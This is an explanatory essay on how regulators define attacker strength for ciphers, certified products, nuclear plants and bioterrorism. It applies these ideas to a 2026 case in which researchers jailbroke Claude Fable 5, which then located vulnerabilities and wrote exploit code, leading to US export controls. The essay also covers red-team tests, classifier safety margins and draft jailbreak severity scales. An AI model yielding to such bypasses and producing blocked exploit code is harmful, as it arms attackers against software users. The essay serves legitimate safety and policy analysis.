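People who set rules for ciphers, computer products and nuclear plants also had to decide how strong an attacker to assume, often with little evidence about real attacks. Their methods range from a calculation anyone can repeat to a secret list a government commission votes on. A US assessment of bioterrorism shows what can go wrong when analysts assume an attacker who doesn't respond to defences.

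### A price list for breaking ciphers

A cipher scrambles data with a secret key. An attacker who knows the cipher but not the key can always try every possible key, and each extra bit of key length doubles the number to try. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) used this to estimate which key lengths different attackers could break with the technology of late 1995. At the time, US policy generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys, while the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES) used 56 bits.

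The table shows how long each attacker would need on average to find one key, using the fastest equipment listed for that attacker.

| Attacker | Budget | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Bits needed for protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | Spare computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Hacker | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 |
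| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

The small business's $10,000 buys 25 programmable chips, each of which tests 30 million keys a second. There are 2<sup>56</sup> possible DES keys, and on average the right one turns up halfway through the search, so the time needed is

2<sup>55</sup> / (25 × 30,000,000) ≈ 48 million seconds,

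or 556 days. If the chips run for three years, they find about two keys, at $5,000 each. The same chips find a 40-bit key in 12 minutes, for eight cents.

A corporate department has 30 times as much money as a small business but finds a DES key about 4,000 times as fast, because it can afford to have custom chips designed. With the small business's type of chip, it would need 19 days. A bigger budget may therefore give an attacker a better method as well as more attempts, and an evaluator who only multiplies a weak attacker's results would miss the effect of the better method.

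Blaze and colleagues based their minimum key length for all users on the intelligence agency, which could find a DES key in 12 seconds. A 75-bit key is 19 bits longer, so finding one would take the agency about 524,000 times as long, or about 70 days, and cost about $19 million. The researchers also wanted data to stay secret for 20 years. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, that requires about 14 more bits, so they recommended at least 90.

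Blaze and colleagues point out that 128-bit encryption typically needs little more computing than 40-bit encryption, so there is rarely any reason to match the strength of a cipher to the value of the data. It is therefore reasonable to protect even ordinary business data against an intelligence agency. The adversarial-training experiments by Howe and colleagues suggest that AI developers can't strengthen their defenses with so little extra computing.

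The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, tested such estimates in July 1998 with a machine built from custom chips for less than $250,000. The machine found a DES key in 56 hours. At about 90 billion keys a second, an average search would take longer, about four and a half days. Blaze and colleagues had expected an attacker with $300,000 to need three hours, so they had overestimated the attacker's speed more than thirtyfold. But that error amounts to only about five bits of key length, and they were right that DES was no longer safe against a moderately rich attacker.

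According to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), the Business Software Alliance, a software industry group, hired the seven researchers, who apparently produced the report after a one-day meeting. Companies that wanted to sell stronger encryption abroad had a reason to welcome a frightening estimate. But the report gives the chip prices and speeds, so readers can redo the division without having to trust the researchers' motives.

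The calculation assumes that the cipher has no weakness that would let an attacker skip most of the keys, an assumption that arithmetic can't confirm. Blaze and colleagues admit that cryptographers consider this assumption rash and that many would recommend keys at least twice as long as the calculation requires.

### Keys with an expiry date

Some cryptographers prefer not to estimate the attacker's budget. Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, consider it virtually impossible to derive a security margin from the attacker's power, since organisations struggle even to identify their attackers. They start instead from a level of protection that was adequate in the past. They assume that DES was secure enough for commercial use until 1982 and calculate the key length that would take equivalent effort to break in later years. If computing power per dollar doubles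 every 18 months, the key needs two more bits every three years, so 56 bits in 1982 corresponds to 68 bits in 2000.

Anthropic's commitment to match its first Constitutional Classifiers also starts from a past level, but it does not include the regular increases that keep protection constant in Lenstra and Verheul's method.

NIST turns the same reasoning into deadlines. It rates each approved cipher by its security strength, which is the length in bits of an ideal key that would be equally hard to find. Under its key-management guidance of May 2020, US agencies may protect new data with 112-bit strength through 2030 and must use at least 128 bits from 2031. They may still decrypt old data with a retired cipher, at their own risk. NIST therefore sets a retirement date without waiting for somebody to break the cipher, which gives users years to prepare.

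A deadline for replacing weak encryption can't protect data that an attacker has already copied. An attacker who stored an encrypted message in 1996 can decrypt it today if its key was too short. Open-weight models have a similar problem, because a developer that later finds the safeguards too weak can't recall downloaded copies.

Regulators could give safeguard tests an expiry date in the same way, but they would have much less basis for choosing it. The cost of a jailbreak can drop sharply on the day someone publishes one, rather than falling at a fairly steady rate like the cost of trying every encryption key.

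### Points for time, skill and equipment

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, measure an attacker's strength without putting a price on it. Evaluators look for ways to break a product and score each attack on five factors. The total, called the attack potential, shows how capable an attacker must be to carry out that attack. These are the points in version 3.1 of the evaluation methodology, with some of the steps for time left out:

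| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built kinds 9 |

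In an invented example, an expert can break a firewall in three weeks with public documents, easy access and specialised equipment. The attack scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 1 for access and 4 for equipment, or 15 in total. A product's level depends on the score of its easiest attack. A score below 10 gives no rating, 10 to 13 gives "basic", 14 to 19 "enhanced-basic", 20 to 24 "moderate", and 25 or more "high". If this is the easiest attack on the firewall, the product resists attackers with "enhanced-basic" potential. A maker that had aimed for "moderate" would have to fix the weakness or accept the lower level.

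This scheme distinguishes attackers who would look the same if rated by a single number. Two attacks may both take a week, but one needs only a laptop and the other needs an expert with the product's secret design documents. AI developers' reports often hide this difference by giving only the hours spent or only the success rate.

The scale would need changes to work for chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute's times of 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another would both score 0, because both are under a day. If each attack needed an expert with public knowledge, ordinary equipment and unlimited access, each would total 6, so neither system would get a rating and the scale wouldn't distinguish them. If bans made access to the second system "moderate", its total would rise to 10, just enough for the lowest level.

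Adding the points also treats very different obstacles as interchangeable. Six months of a layman's time scores 17, the same as an expert's skill plus critical inside knowledge. The committee that wrote the scale chose these values by judgement, so a total of 17 doesn't correspond to any particular cost. The certificate covers only the version of the product that the evaluators tested, which suits a firewall better than a chatbot whose developer updates its filters every few weeks.

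### The attackers a nuclear plant must stop

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes an attacker in physical terms. Its "design basis threat", explained in GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), is the attack that every plant must be ready to defend against. It specifies the number of attackers, their training, weapons and tactics, and the largest vehicle bomb they might use. The exact figures are secret, and the public regulations mention only several well-trained people with hand-carried weapons and a knowledgeable insider to help them.

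The commission wrote the first version in the late 1970s. After the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center and an intruder's drive into a nuclear site that year, it added a vehicle bomb. It increased the number of attackers after September 11, 2001. Few terrorists have attempted anything like a ground assault on a reactor, so the commission's staff use evidence from attacks on other targets. They consider who has used a given weapon, how often, how well guarded the targets were, and whether the attacks happened in a stable country or a civil war. The assumed number of attackers, for example, falls within the size range of most known terrorist cells.

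Nuclear plants don't have to stop the strongest attack imaginable. A 1967 rule, originally adopted with Cuba in mind, exempts them from defending against an "enemy of the United States". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also leaves attacks from the air mainly to the government, because it doesn't think private guards can reasonably be expected to stop them. By contrast, Anthropic's recommendations for the most capable AI models include defending against users backed by leading states.

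To test a plant, a professional team stages mock attacks and tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation. The guards and attackers carry laser equipment that simulates weapons. The guards pass if they protect the vital equipment, even if they don't defeat the attackers. The attacking team may not exceed the design basis threat in numbers, explosives, weapons or tactics. None of the AI rules now in force requires both human attackers and stated limits on their capabilities.

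An inspection typically has only three mock attacks over three days. If a plant loses each one independently with probability *p*, it wins all three with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>. This is about 5% when *p* is 0.63, so three wins can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that a plant would lose 60% of attacks. The commission had recently approved an optional harder test for plants that clearly won the first two attacks, which would reveal more about the strongest plants. It also increased inspections from once every eight years to once every three.

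The results also depend on secrecy. GAO watched three inspections and found that a lapse in protecting the planned scenario may have helped the guards at one of them perform better. At another, GAO considered the plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". By November 2005, the commission had inspected only 20 of the 65 sites against the new threat, so GAO thought it too early to conclude that all of them could withstand it.

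### When the defender helps to define the attacker

GAO also investigated how the commission had arrived at the threat it adopted in April 2003. The staff who analysed intelligence had sent a draft to the nuclear industry and others in January and collected comments while they were still analysing the threat. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to several items, partly on grounds of cost:

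| Item in the draft | The industry's objection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle bomb | Unlikely, and some sites had too little land to keep it at a safe distance | Staff cut it to the size the industry had proposed |
| Certain weapons | One would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year | Staff removed several, and the commissioners removed two more |
| Violent insider | $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Staff kept it, but the commissioners let plants reduce the likelihood by screening employees |

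GAO concluded that this process made it appear that the staff had based changes on "what industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against" rather than on the terrorist threat. It didn't find that the industry had dictated the result. Officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis, and gave reasons such as how rarely terrorists had used bombs as large as the one in the draft. Danielle Brian, director of the Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group, went further, telling Congress that the report detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*).

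GAO's more cautious reading fits its evidence better, but the commissioners' decision on weapons is harder to justify. They removed two weapons that the staff had kept based on intelligence. One had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason in the document recording the decision, though some explained their votes individually. One thought the weapons were characteristic of an enemy state, and another wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against them.

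GAO accepted that commissioners may take such limits into account, but criticized them for having no explicit criteria. Without criteria, nobody could tell how much the final threat reflected what plants could afford rather than what terrorists could do. GAO recommended that the commission write criteria and have a different office collect the industry's comments. Officials objected that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. GAO later recorded that the commission had changed its procedure so that the threat staff give senior managers an initial assessment before taking any part in collecting comments.

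Congress also intervened with a 2005 law that made the commission consider 12 factors, including attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates, when it revised its definition of the threat (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The commission then proposed changes such as adding a vehicle bomb that attackers coordinate with a second assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006). A legislature that doesn't trust an agency's choice of attacker can thus tell the agency what to consider without setting the numbers itself.

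AI developers face a stronger version of this conflict of interest. The nuclear industry commented on a threat that a public agency had drafted, but most AI companies write their own threat models and then pay for the safeguards those threat models require. A regulator could have one group estimate what attackers can do and another decide how much of that a developer must resist. If the second group chose a weaker attacker than the first had described, it would have to give a reason.

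### Terrorists as rolls of a die

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used another method in its 2006 risk assessment of biological attacks, which ranked 28 biological agents to guide spending on defence. The assessment broke an attack into a sequence of steps, such as choosing a target and acquiring a pathogen, and experts assigned a probability to each outcome. A computer combined these probabilities with estimates of the resulting deaths.

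In 2008, a National Research Council committee criticised this approach in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. A terrorist may well choose another target if a city strengthens its defences, whereas strengthening buildings doesn't change where an earthquake strikes. The committee argued that analysts should therefore derive the probability of each choice from the attacker's aims and the defences the attacker can observe.

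*Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood's appendix to the review, contains damage figures that show how assigning fixed probabilities to attacks can waste money. A government can buy one of two defences against three possible attacks. Suppose its experts give attack 2 an 80% chance and each of the others 10%. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

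| Defence | Damage from attack 1 | From attack 2 | From attack 3 | Average the experts expect | Worst the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Defence A | 10 | 5 | 7 | 5.7 | 10 |
| Defence B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.7 | 8 |

Going by the experts' average, the government should buy defence A. It is also cheaper, at 2 units of money against 3. But an attacker who sees defence A will use attack 1 and do as much damage as if the government had spent nothing. Defence B looks worse on average, yet it reduces the damage from every attack. (The figures leave out emergency measures after an attack, which Brown and colleagues model separately.)

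Attackers can also undermine a defence they haven't seen if they research their options before choosing. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine two attacks that would each kill a million people. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. An analyst who knows only these odds will expect plan B and defend heavily against it.

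But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B will work. The attacker then uses plan B in the 60% of cases where it will succeed, and plan A in the rest. Heavy defence against plan B saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000). Splitting the defence saves 576,000, because it also helps when the attacker switches to plan A (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). If the attacker can learn very little in advance, concentrating the defence on plan B is better. The defender therefore needs to know what the attacker can find out as well as what the attacker prefers.

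AI developers can easily make the same mistake with safeguards. A developer that counts past jailbreaks and strengthens the filter that failed most often is treating those counts as fixed probabilities. But attackers may switch to another company's model, as Zhipu's employees did, or to a subject or product that the developer protects less.

### How far the criticism goes

Five scientists from the committee restated its case in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that the method would have rated the September 11 attacks as insignificant, because it would have multiplied the deaths by a small probability for each of the terrorists' choices. This argument is weaker than the one about switching targets, because any correct method gives a low expected toll to a sufficiently rare attack. The method's error is treating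 the choices of target and weapon as chance events, when the terrorists selected them together to achieve their aim.

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) later proposed a bioterrorism model in which attackers observe weaknesses. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, Parnell said that treating adversaries' decisions as uncertain hazards can change how risks are ranked and may underestimate them. These criticisms aren't fully independent, since Parnell and Gerald Brown both sat on the committee and at least one of them co-wrote each paper described here.

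Other analysts defended fixed probabilities. Ezell and colleagues, whose paper prompted Brown and Cox's reply, saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of a terrorist attack and that of a natural disaster, as long as the estimate reflects current knowledge. DHS (2008) also prepared a technical response to the committee's draft. Besides questioning how the assessment handled adaptation, the committee had found mathematical errors and needless complexity, and it recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

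Assuming a perfectly rational attacker can be misleading too. Mass Transit's *Research Points to Improved Terrorist Prediction Models* reports Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller's objection that current models assume terrorists want only to maximise damage, have stable preferences and judge their chances objectively. A group that prefers a familiar weapon or a symbolic target may ignore the attack that would do most harm. Planning for the worst case still limits the damage such a group can do, but defenders may spend money guarding against attacks that nobody wants to carry out.

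One of the National Research Council committee's suggestions, red teaming, needs no mathematical model of the attacker. The committee notes that a red team that tries to win for the adversary helps reveal how a defender would respond to each course of action. The players can switch targets without anyone having assigned a probability to the switch, although their aims may still differ from those of real terrorists.

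### Calculated and measured strength

These four cases differ most in how the attacker's strength enters the rule and in who can check it.

| Field | Measure of the attacker | Test of the defence | Can outsiders check the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | Budget and date | Calculation, plus a public search for shortcuts | Yes |
| Common Criteria | Points for five factors | Evaluators' attacks on the product | Partly, since the scale is public but the scoring takes judgement |
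| Nuclear plants | People, weapons and tactics | Mock attacks | No, because the details are secret |
| 2006 bioterrorism assessment | Experts' probabilities | None, since it ranks threats | Only in part, because DHS originally classified it as secret |

The rule for ciphers is the clearest but also the hardest to apply to AI safeguards, because evaluators can estimate the work needed to break a safeguard only by attacking it.

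Even for a cipher, the calculation gives only an upper limit on the work an attacker needs. Confidence that nobody will find a shortcut comes from failed attacks, as it does for a chatbot. Blaze and colleagues wrote that experts widely believed DES to be of very high quality because researchers had studied it extensively in public. By then, DES had been in use unchanged for about 20 years. AI developers replace models and filters within months and publish few of the details, so a failed search becomes weaker evidence about the product people are using unless evaluators repeat it on each new version.

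## The 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models on the market, after researchers got past its safeguards. No standard specified how strong an attacker an AI model's safeguards must stop, as the rules for nuclear plants do for their guards. As a result, officials and the developer disagreed about how much the bypass mattered, and by then the model was already public.

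### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to everyone, with new classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. If these flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5, which has no cyber safeguards, went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in a programme called Project Glasswing.

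The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off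 both models worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Restoring Mythos 5 to selected users first makes sense if the government was concerned about who could use the model as well as how well its safeguards worked.

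### What testers had found before launch

In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, the company put the total red-teaming of Fable's safeguards at thousands of hours. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had all taken part. Anthropic described these tests when it launched the model:

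| Test | Did the attacker adapt? | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks with the classifiers switched on | No | No attempt to evade the safeguards | No progress on the tasks |
| Single harmful cyber requests from an outside partner | No | With and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable answered none |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Yes | 400 turns on a short task, with restarts after a block | More resistant than earlier public models |
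| External bounty | Yes | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | A "brief initial testing window" | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |

Both perfect scores come from the tests in which nobody adapted. The hacking tasks are the weakest evidence because nobody tried to get around the refusals. OpenAI dropped a similar test for the same reason. The partner's test was harder, but its 30 techniques were already public, so Anthropic could have prepared for them.

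The bounty provides better evidence. If participants had a constant chance of success per hour, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would show with 95% confidence that such people need at least 333 hours on average to find one. But the UK institute's specialists made progress in a short time, so the bounty hunters' record may be weak evidence of how long experts would take. Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't include the length of the institute's test or how close its testers came.

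After launch, someone using the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article in Resilient Cyber's newsletter for security professionals. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI searched for one in July and didn't find one either, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

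None of this testing showed how hard a narrow bypass would be to find, and the government acted on a narrow one. Anthropic considered narrow jailbreaks unavoidable with current technology. It had aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and to keep any others narrow, and it relied on monitoring to catch attackers who succeeded. It would have been most useful to know how much effort Amazon's researchers needed, because a bypass that took ten minutes would have been much more worrying than one that took a specialist team a month. Anthropic's posts don't report the researchers' hours, attempts or costs.

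### The dispute over the bypass

The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined the case, and Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Outsiders therefore know the officials' reasons mainly through the company. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that Anthropic understood the government believed there was a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

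Officials could reasonably have worried that a technique that revealed simple flaws in one report might reveal serious ones after an attacker had worked on it. The bypass came within days of launch, and by Anthropic's account the underlying model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The officials may also have known about the British progress towards a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic had announced at launch.

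Anthropic called the bypass a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" at most. It said on June 12 that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. By June 30, it had run more thorough tests, in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work.

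Resilient Cyber says Katie Moussouris, a security specialist outside Anthropic, reviewed parts of Amazon's report and discussed the episode on a podcast. It cites her in support of Anthropic's view that this was a borderline case rather than a unique offensive capability.

The comparison with other models is the strongest part of Anthropic's case. If Haiku 4.5 can produce the same code, an attacker gains nothing by getting it from Fable, and the order left Haiku available to everyone. But the comparison covers only the results in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could have got from Fable with the same technique and more time. To find that out, a red team would have had to try extending Amazon's bypass to harder tasks.

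Anthropic's description of the exploit code as routine is also open to question. A few days after the controls ended, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's cyber classifiers should block. It sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted people |
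| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but still block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow |

The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report belong in the low-risk category if other models could find them. But exploit development is on the high-risk list, and Anthropic writes that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. So the safeguards apparently let through something they should have stopped, even if the result was harmless. Officials were right to call that a bypass, and Anthropic was probably right that this particular bypass posed little danger.

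### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Fable launched with a much wider margin than any earlier model, so this margin was already in place when Amazon's researchers found their bypass. Anthropic afterwards added an improved classifier aimed at the technique they had used.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and requests that score 70 or more are harmful (all the numbers in this example are invented). An ordinary filter blocks requests that score 60 or more, while a filter with a wide margin blocks those that score 40 or more. An attacker then finds wording that lowers any request's score by 20 points. This gets requests that originally scored below 80 past the ordinary filter, including some harmful ones. It also gets some requests past the wide-margin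 filter, but only those that originally scored below 60, none of which are harmful. To get harmful help from a system with the wide-margin filter, the attacker would have to lower a request's score by more than 30 points, rather than the 10 needed for the ordinary filter.

The wide margin therefore delays an adaptive attacker, who has to keep improving a technique that has already begun to work. It also makes successful attacks harder to count. The first disguised request to get past the filter would be a success if evaluators count every answer that the filter should have blocked, but a failure if they count only harmful answers. Anthropic used the second standard when it said that the jailbreaks reported so far had reached only the margin or, in some cases, ambiguous behaviour just beyond it.

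Legitimate users pay for the margin, since the filter in the example also blocks their requests between 40 and 60. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes harmful requests as well as mistakes, so it isn't a rate of false refusals. It also hides who gets blocked. If 50 of every 1,000 sessions trigger the safeguards, and security professionals account for 80 sessions and 40 of the triggers, the safeguards interrupt half of their sessions and only about 1% of everyone else's. (The split between users is invented.)

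Biologists and chemists were affected more, because Anthropic sent most requests in their fields to Opus 4.8. The Resilient Cyber article describes how the cyber filter switched its author to Opus while he was using Fable to look for research on jailbreaks. A switch disrupts the user's work less than a refusal, but a security team still loses the stronger model for work it may need to do. Anthropic also began to keep all traffic to the two models for 30 days to study attacks, which it said had carried "real costs" with customers.

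The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. That figure covers one known technique, without an attacker adapting to the classifier. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

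CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of the original safeguards even though another part had suspended the model they protected.

### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July 2026, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

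Anthropic's scale rates jailbreaks on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is the number of targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. The total points determine one of five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Evaluators may raise the result if the points understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

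A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0, the lowest score, regardless of how it rates on other criteria. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would get that score unless evaluators chose to raise it. Anthropic helped write the scale, and the finding was the government's reason for suspending its model. The score may be correct, but a regulator would want somebody else to run the comparison with other models.

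In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, published a similar draft called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About as capable in cyberattacks as a model without safeguards |
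| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs highly knowledgeable people to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a great deal of money for computation, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a final rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how much the other scores can change it. When a jailbreak scores zero, the developer should still address it through its ordinary policies and security ratings. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test Version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and accept comments until December 21. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

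Suppose a well-funded team spends weeks and a large computing budget to find a jailbreak that restores a model's full hacking ability, both for finding vulnerabilities and for writing malware, but that only an expert can steer. Under the Forum's draft, this hypothetical jailbreak would score 3 for capability gain, 3 for scope, 0 for deployment and 0 for discovery. The simple total is 6 out of 12, leaving aside the special role of capability gain. That total can rise without any change to the model or its safeguards. If the team publishes the technique, discovery rises to 3 and the total to 9. If somebody then builds a tool that lets novices use it, deployment also rises to 3 and the total reaches 12.

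### How search effort lowers the score

In that example, the difficulty of the search takes three points off the total. This deduction makes sense because a technique that nobody else can find is less likely to cause harm. Its size should depend on how much attackers spend looking.

Suppose each dollar spent on searching has the same small chance of finding the jailbreak. Let *C* be the average cost of finding it and *S* the total that attackers spend in a year. The chance that at least one of them finds it within the year is

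1 − e<sup>−*S*/*C*</sup>.

With *C* = $100,000 and *S* = $50,000 (both invented), the chance is 39%, so the expected harm over the year is 61% lower than if the technique were public from the start. If better tools cut the cost of searching fivefold, *C* falls to $20,000 and the chance rises to 92%. The expected harm is then only 8% lower, even though attackers spend no more than before. A score of 0 for ease of discovery might be reasonable in the first case but would badly understate the danger in the second.

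The calculation also assumes that a finder keeps the technique secret. If one finder publishes it, the discount disappears. Anthropic's draft gives a discoverability score of 0 to techniques that need months of specialist work, and also mentions ones that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. But a reporter's silence doesn't prevent someone else from finding the same technique. If a researcher finds an easy bypass in an afternoon and reports it privately, the draft could support a score of 0 because the report is confidential, or the top score because the technique is almost as easy to find as a public one. It would be safer to score such a technique by the effort its finder needed.

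To score discoverability, evaluators therefore need a record of an adaptive search, including the hours, money and access it took. A static test of public jailbreaks can't supply this. Public jailbreaks all get the highest discoverability score, so the test includes none that would be rated lower for being hard to find.

Time also affects capability gain, usually by reducing it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. In its hypothetical, a jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore become easier to find but less useful over time, so its rating could go up or down. Evaluators would have to date each rating and reassess the jailbreak later, much as NIST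 sets retirement dates for ciphers.

Resilient Cyber expects other problems, based on the history of CVSS. For years, US agencies used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what an attacker could reach through it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach with one that considers such factors. Jailbreak scores could mislead in the same way. The same technique might work on a customer-service chatbot and on an agent that controls a company's servers, but it could do far more damage through the agent. The article also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. It suggests moving the work to an independent body, preferably a scoring project that the author helped to found at OWASP, a software security organisation.

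### Deciding without an agreed attacker

Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a product used by "hundreds of millions of people". It argued that if the government applied that standard to everyone, developers could release hardly any new models. The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, but evidence from other systems supports it. Red teams have found jailbreaks in nearly every model they have tested seriously. According to Resilient Cyber, the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a mathematical proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can stop every jailbreak.

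Such a proof shows that a bypass exists, but not how much it costs to find. A government that suspends models whenever someone finds a bypass will mostly learn which models attracted the best searchers. This policy would also give developers a reason to search less thoroughly before release and to discourage outsiders from looking. AI Frontiers argues that outside researchers need effective ways to report jailbreaks, and cites the Fable shutdown as an example of how serious even an allegedly narrow jailbreak can be.

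If the two sides had agreed on what kind of attacker to assume, they could have argued about a measurement. For example, a rule might allow suspension if three skilled people with $30,000 and two weeks can get help with real attacks that no other available model provides. Amazon's finding would not have met that test if Anthropic's comparison was correct. Officials could have asked CAISI to repeat the comparison and spend the rest of the two weeks trying to extend the bypass. They might still have wanted a temporary suspension while CAISI worked, since a serious bypass could do harm within days, but Anthropic and its customers would have known what result would end the suspension.

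The case shows that the lack of a standard can have serious consequences even when a developer has tested its safeguards for thousands of hours, because the testing was for universal jailbreaks and the order was apparently about something else. It doesn't show that the government made the wrong decision, since the government's evidence remains largely secret and nobody can observe what attackers would have done with Fable during the 18 days. One episode also can't show how often such disputes will arise.

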